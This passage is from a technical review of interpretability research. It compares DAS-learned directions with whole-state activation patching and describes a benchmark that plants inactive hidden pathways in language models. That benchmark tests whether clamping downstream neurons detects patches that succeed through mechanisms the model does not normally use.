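Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison into a procedure, which they call the route test:

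1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site in its best context, with a 95% confidence interval.
2. If the interval lies above zero, divide the learned effect by this figure. A ratio clearly above 1 is an excess, which should not count as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the interval does not lie above zero, but the learned effect is significantly positive and significantly larger, call the site off-route. The learned effect is then not evidence that the network uses the site.
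4. Repeat the learned patch with attention frozen, to see how much of its effect depends on changes in attention.

Once the researcher has chosen the context, the test uses no gradients and takes at most five patched runs per test pair. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in multiples of T. The last row comes from a different sentence, about a doctor and a vaccination.

| Site | Learned effect | Whole state, best context | Learned effect, attention frozen |
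|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

The result for "sweet" in layer 8 is what we would hope to see from a direction the network uses. The last two sites are off-route, but for "very" most of the effect remains when attention is frozen, so attention can't fully explain it. A ratio below 1, as in the first row, isn't evidence against a direction, because the reference may include an effect that the site produces jointly with another region.

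Because the test measures only the size of an effect, a direction of the wrong kind can pass it. In the three-unit network, the disputed direction fails if we take h1 and h2 as the site but passes if we take the entire hidden layer. As with the null-space removal test, the result depends on which units the researcher groups together.

Whole-state patching is also an imperfect measure of what a site normally contributes. The reference replaces only the last token of a region and adds at most one other region, so it misses effects that need three regions together. Later layers can also compensate for a patch, as McGrath and colleagues found, which makes the reference too low. The reference can also be too high, as in Pythia-410m, where replacing the states at the adjective and verb of a review moved the answer by about 120% of T, apparently because the mixture of two runs pushed the output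 further than either input would.

Tanyel and Ayvaz don't claim the test settles whether an off-route effect is an illusion or a discovery about latent structure. They leave open whether any input can activate these routes without an edit. They measured models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and inside the network they tested only single directions.

### Published results under the same comparison

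Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for finding directions by how strongly their patches change a model's answers on 29 grammar tasks. DAS ranked first, and its score was typically two to three times that of whole-state patching, a baseline. Across tasks and model sizes, DAS beat the baseline in 251 of 261 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740.

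Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's results in six models to find out whether DAS had found better sites to intervene on. Whole-state patching had about the same effect at DAS's best sites as at its own best sites, so DAS's lead came almost entirely from having a larger effect than whole-state patching at the same sites. They also found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the two sentences, which affected 19 of the tasks. Correcting this raised the difference of means almost to the level of whole-state patching, but DAS remained well above that level.

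CausalGym had already partly corrected for this by subtracting each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS was no more selective than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes. But a control task corrects only the overall score for a task and can't show which sites have inflated scores.

The reanalysis supported some of CausalGym's conclusions. In sentences such as "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught", the opening "No" makes "any" a suitable next word. CausalGym had concluded that this information moves from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb, and whole-state patching in Pythia-1b showed the same path. However, DAS still gave effects of 1.1 to 1.4 times T at "No" from layer 6 onwards, where whole-state patching had an effect of at most 0.06. Someone who looked only at the DAS results could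 easily have concluded that the network still relied on the first word in those layers.

The DAS direction in GPT-2's residual stream that Makelov and colleagues presented as faithful also has a larger effect than the whole stream. The direction they calculated from the name movers' attention, without a search, reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, less than patching the whole stream did. They suggested that the DAS direction had a larger effect than this one because it also influences other attention heads. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the DAS direction has a larger effect than the whole stream, which reaches those heads too. An objective that rewards the largest possible change explains both results.

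The excess means that the direction's effect overstates how much of the name-order signal the network itself sends through that site. This doesn't refute their case for the direction, which rests mainly on evidence about which heads write to it and which read it.

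## How often wrong-pathway successes occur, and whether they can be detected

A patch can succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, but researchers disagree about how often this happens. Makelov and colleagues argued that most MLP layers between two communicating components contain a misleading direction. Wu and colleagues agreed that such directions will be common, but found the evidence for illusions in real language models weak.

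A researcher with a successful patch needs to know what share of similar successes depend on a pathway the network doesn't normally use, and counting misleading directions doesn't give that share. It is hard to measure because nobody knows which successes in a real network are genuine, so researchers can't check whether a detector is right. The obvious warning sign is a patched activation far from natural ones, but this also appears when the divergence is harmless. Grant and colleagues left open how to recognise pernicious divergence, which makes a patch misleading about the normal mechanism.

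In their preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) dealt with the first problem by planting hidden pathways in trained language models. They could switch these pathways off, so they knew which patches depended on them. The preprint covers GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Planted pathways

In the agreement task, the model reads a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" and has to prefer "are" to "is". In the gender task, it reads "The king from Paris said that" and has to prefer "he" to "she". In both tasks, a patch into the residual stream succeeds if the model then prefers the answer to the other prompt.

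A planted unit sits two or four layers after the patched site. It reads the input of that layer's MLP at the last token, x, along a direction u and computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and doesn't change the model's decisions. Suppose u·x never exceeds 5 on these prompts, its standard deviation is 2, and b is 5.5. A patch that raises u·x to 7.5, one standard deviation above b, then activates the unit. In most versions, exceeding b by one standard deviation moves the logit difference between the two answers by about 3.

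Each altered model has 24 such units. Half of them read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so a patch can reach them by exaggerating an ordinary difference. The others read directions that hardly vary, like the dormant directions of Makelov and colleagues. There are four families of pathway, which differ in what the units do once they are active:

| Family | What an active unit does |
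|---|---|
| Silent | Writes directly to the residual stream as a new neuron |
| Hijack | Drives one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer |
| Distributed | Drives 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | Drives 128 existing neurons but keeps each within its natural range |

The first three families are unit-visible because at least one neuron behaves in a way it never does on benchmark prompts. In the in-range family, only the combination of values is new. For example, if two neurons' activations always add up to 1 on natural inputs, setting both to 1 is unnatural even if each sometimes reaches 1 by itself.

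The researchers then compared each patched run to the same run with the planted units switched off. If the logit difference in favour of the new answer is 2 with the units on and −1 with them off, the patch succeeded only because of the planted pathway, and the researchers call it a wrong-mechanism success. If the two values are 5 and 2, the patch would have succeeded without the planted units, but those units supplied more than half of the margin, so the researchers call it pathway-dominated.

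The interventions patched whole states, average differences between the two classes, and directions found by DAS, sometimes exaggerating the change. There were 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, each a combination of settings such as model, task, site and pathway family. Some configurations had no planted pathway, for comparison.

### Distance at the patched site

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, already uses distance from natural activations as a safeguard. Its check, based on the work of Grant and colleagues, measures the Mahalanobis distance between a patched activation and the average natural one, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. If the distance exceeds 2, the library labels the patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference and pernicious if it is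 above.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar check on a Gemma 3 model. The altered activations had nearly the same direction and length as the originals. The interventions changed the activations by about the same amount at every token position tested, although they had the causal effect at only one. This is good evidence that the interventions didn't simply disrupt the model, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that starts at the effective position.

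Liu and Chen tested several such distances on successful patches only. They evaluated each distance by its AUROC, the probability that it is larger for a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than for a randomly chosen other success. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means that wrong-mechanism successes tend to have smaller distances than the others.

One measure was the distance to the nearest natural activation. Another, local PCA, measured the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across the four models and all pathway families, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more natural than the others. On the agreement task, they scored between 0.20 and 0.62. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 over both tasks, depending on the model and the pathway.

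The researchers suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. Reversing the measures would not fix them, because most of the scores were slightly above 0.5 on the agreement task in the larger Pythia model.

These results also cast doubt on the rule in *reward-lens*. A patch that reverses the model's answer has a large effect by definition, so for successful patches the rule depends almost entirely on Mahalanobis distance. Liu and Chen didn't test the library, and reward models may behave differently.

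Distance measures also flag harmless patches. In a small artificial network, researchers set each measure's threshold to catch 90% of the patches that relied on a hidden pathway. At that threshold, the measures also flagged 93 to 100% of patches whose divergence was harmless because it lay in the null space.

### Clamping the neurons downstream

Liu and Chen therefore look at what happens after the patched site. Their test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, works as follows:

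1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and sort the runs by answer. For each answer, record the range of every MLP neuron in the later layers at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Patch the model, and note its answer and the logit difference.
3. Repeat the patched run, but hold each of those neurons within the range recorded for that answer. Start with the earliest layer, so that later layers respond to the restricted values.
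4. Measure how much of the margin disappears, and divide it by the model's typical margin on ordinary prompts.

Suppose a patched model's margin for "she" is 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical margin is 3. The score is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, which means that keeping the neurons within the ranges seen when the model naturally outputs "she" reduced the margin by one full typical margin. The test can be run without knowing where a pathway is or whether one exists. Any change that has no effect on the later layers also scores zero.

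The table compares clamping with the nearest-neighbour distance for successful patches. Each cell gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models and both tasks.

| Family | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
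| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for the first three families are inflated because clamping a silent unit to its natural range means setting it to zero, which is almost the same operation that defined the right answer. The hijack and distributed families are a fairer test, but they still produce the kind of abnormality that clamping is designed to detect. Liu and Chen say that these scores are an upper bound.

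The in-range family lacks this advantage, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 there on the three larger models. In GPT-2, clamping did well on agreement (0.94) but was near chance on gender (0.54).

In the last column, the researchers first moved each layer's activations to the nearest point on a surface fitted to similar natural activations, so that unusual combinations could also count as abnormal. This raised the in-range scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and in Qwen's agreement task. In Qwen's gender task, the score was 0.48, and no method they tried was reliably better than chance.

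The scores also depend on how they are averaged and on the hardware used. When the researchers pooled the patches from different configurations, the clamping scores for GPT-2 on gender fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77 for the unit-visible families. Repeating one configuration on a different graphics processor lowered the clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66. I think clamping's advantage over site distance is convincing, because it scored much higher in every unit-visible case, but small differences between versions of the test mean little.

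### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

The benchmark also shows whether a search will use a hidden pathway if one is available. Liu and Chen ran DAS on the altered models and measured what share of its successes were pathway-dominated. These are the results for the three unit-visible families:

| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
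| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, a researcher who trusted interchange accuracy would have been wrong about most of the successes, even though the model still had its original mechanism. Wrong-pathway successes were much less common on the agreement task, which the researchers attribute to a stronger natural signal. DAS also used in-range pathways less, for 6 to 25% of its successes on gender. This is mildly reassuring, because clamping struggles to detect these pathways.

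The figures don't measure how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models, because the researchers chose how strongly the planted units affect the answer and designed some of them to push towards the answer their input direction already indicates. A natural shortcut may be weaker or harder to find.

Another search excluded the 32 directions along which activations at the site vary most, as well as the direction that DAS had found in the original model. If the genuine signal lies in the excluded directions, any success must come from elsewhere. With unit-visible pathways on the gender task, this search still succeeded on 8 to 26% of examples, and 76 to 100% of these successes were pathway-dominated.

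One remedy that worked well in GPT-2 was to penalise the search when later MLP activations departed from those that naturally accompany the target answer. In a matched comparison on the gender task, this cut the pathway-dominated share of successes from at least 98.5% to under 5% for the unit-visible families, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the penalty, the restricted search also succeeded less often on gender, but at least 92% of its remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. This suggests that the penalty helps when a genuine route is available to the search.

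### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to unmodified models and added the task with two names. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than one typical margin. For whole-state patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any GPT-2 or Pythia model, and none were suspicious in Qwen2.5-7B.

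The restricted search gave a different result in Qwen. When it had to avoid only the direction of greatest variation and the original DAS direction, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task were suspicious. When it had to avoid the top four directions, 47 of 155 were. The study's figure of about 30% comes from these two counts. On the gender task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 successes were suspicious, and on the names task none were.

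This 30% isn't directly comparable to the 0.8% in GPT-2 and Pythia, because the searches were different. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search that excluded one direction succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of those successes were suspicious. Liu and Chen think the genuine signal there extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect. Qwen's restricted search succeeded on only about 6% of agreement examples, so the suspicious cases were roughly 2% of all attempts.

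All of Qwen's suspicious cases occurred at the last token in layer 20. In these cases, the patch drove often-active neurons outside their usual range rather than activating normally silent ones. At the same site, none of the whole-state patches and only 2 of 808 DAS successes were suspicious. The researchers call these cases candidates because they can't switch off the supposed pathway without planted units. Clamping can also trigger compensation in later layers, so the result may overstate how much the decision depended on the abnormal neurons.

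#### What the check can miss

As a positive control, the researchers applied the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the altered models. It flagged 80 to 94% of those that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. If a fifth of all successes in an ordinary model depended on in-range pathways, the check would therefore flag only about 0.5% of successes. A rate of 0.8% or less is good evidence against frequent unit-visible pathways in these tasks, but almost no evidence about in-range ones.

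Even for unit-visible pathways, the control may overstate how well they can be detected. In the two largest models, the researchers examined only every second MLP layer, but they always included the layer where they had planted the pathway. A natural pathway could lie in a layer they skipped.

Clamping also restricts only MLP neurons at the last token and leaves attention unrestricted. The name-order direction in GPT-2 that started the dispute works by misdirecting the attention of later heads, so this test might well miss it.

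### Why learned effects can be inflated but rarely suspicious

These low rates don't contradict the finding in *Whose Effect Is It?* that DAS usually had a larger effect than whole-state patching, because a larger effect doesn't require a neuron to leave its natural range. At the readout, the clamping score would be zero even where DAS has three times the effect of changing the whole input, because no later neurons remain to clamp. The disputed direction in the three-unit network does push a unit outside its natural range, by activating one that is otherwise always zero, but its effect is exactly the same as that of patching the whole hidden layer.

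The two studies also count effects of different sizes. Changing the whole input usually moves the model from a typical margin for one answer to a typical margin for the other, so its total effect, T, is about two typical margins. A patch therefore needs an effect of about half of T to reverse a typical answer. The threshold for a suspicious success is one typical margin, which is also about half of T. At sites where only the learned direction worked, most effects were well below this and would not count as successes in Liu and Chen's study.

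At 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching, it also produced the other run's answer significantly more often, with median success rates of 33% for DAS and 16% for whole-state patching. These extra successes would be a good place to look for unused pathways, but DAS could also produce them by exaggerating a signal that the network normally uses. Comparing DAS with whole-state patching can't distinguish these two causes.

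Attention is another reason the results can differ. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that freezing attention at the last position alone removed 43% of the total excess over whole-state patching. The clamping test would detect this part of the effect only if the change in attention also pushed later MLP neurons out of range. Researchers could run both tests on the same patches, freezing attention in one run and clamping MLP neurons in another, to measure how much the two kinds of abnormality overlap.

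### What would settle the question

The most important missing evidence would come from models whose mechanisms are known but weren't planted. Other researchers have built transformers from known algorithms or trained models to contain known circuits, but these are also artificial. A better test would use ordinary models whose normal mechanism researchers have worked out from several kinds of evidence, as Kevin Wang and colleagues did for how GPT-2 chooses between names. A few such cases would show whether natural pathways resemble the planted ones.

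The next priority is better detectors for in-range pathways. The current test misses nearly all of them, so even a very low measured rate is weak evidence that they are rare. Detectors should also cover attention and earlier tokens, and they need a wider sample of ordinary text. Liu and Chen took their natural ranges from the same sentence templates that they patched, and a neuron that leaves its range on those templates may routinely take such values in other text.

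Testing larger models and more tasks would show whether Qwen's result is unusual. The share of agreement successes that DAS routed through planted pathways was higher in the larger models, but the four models come from three different families, so size may not be the cause. Both planted tasks have two fixed answers and a simple template, and the main results only cover models with up to 7 billion parameters.

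A prevalence figure would still depend on which patches we count. Ordinary DAS and restricted DAS gave very different results in the same Qwen model, and an exaggerated patch can activate units that a normal-sized one would not. I think the most useful estimate would come from testing the patches behind a representative sample of published localization claims.
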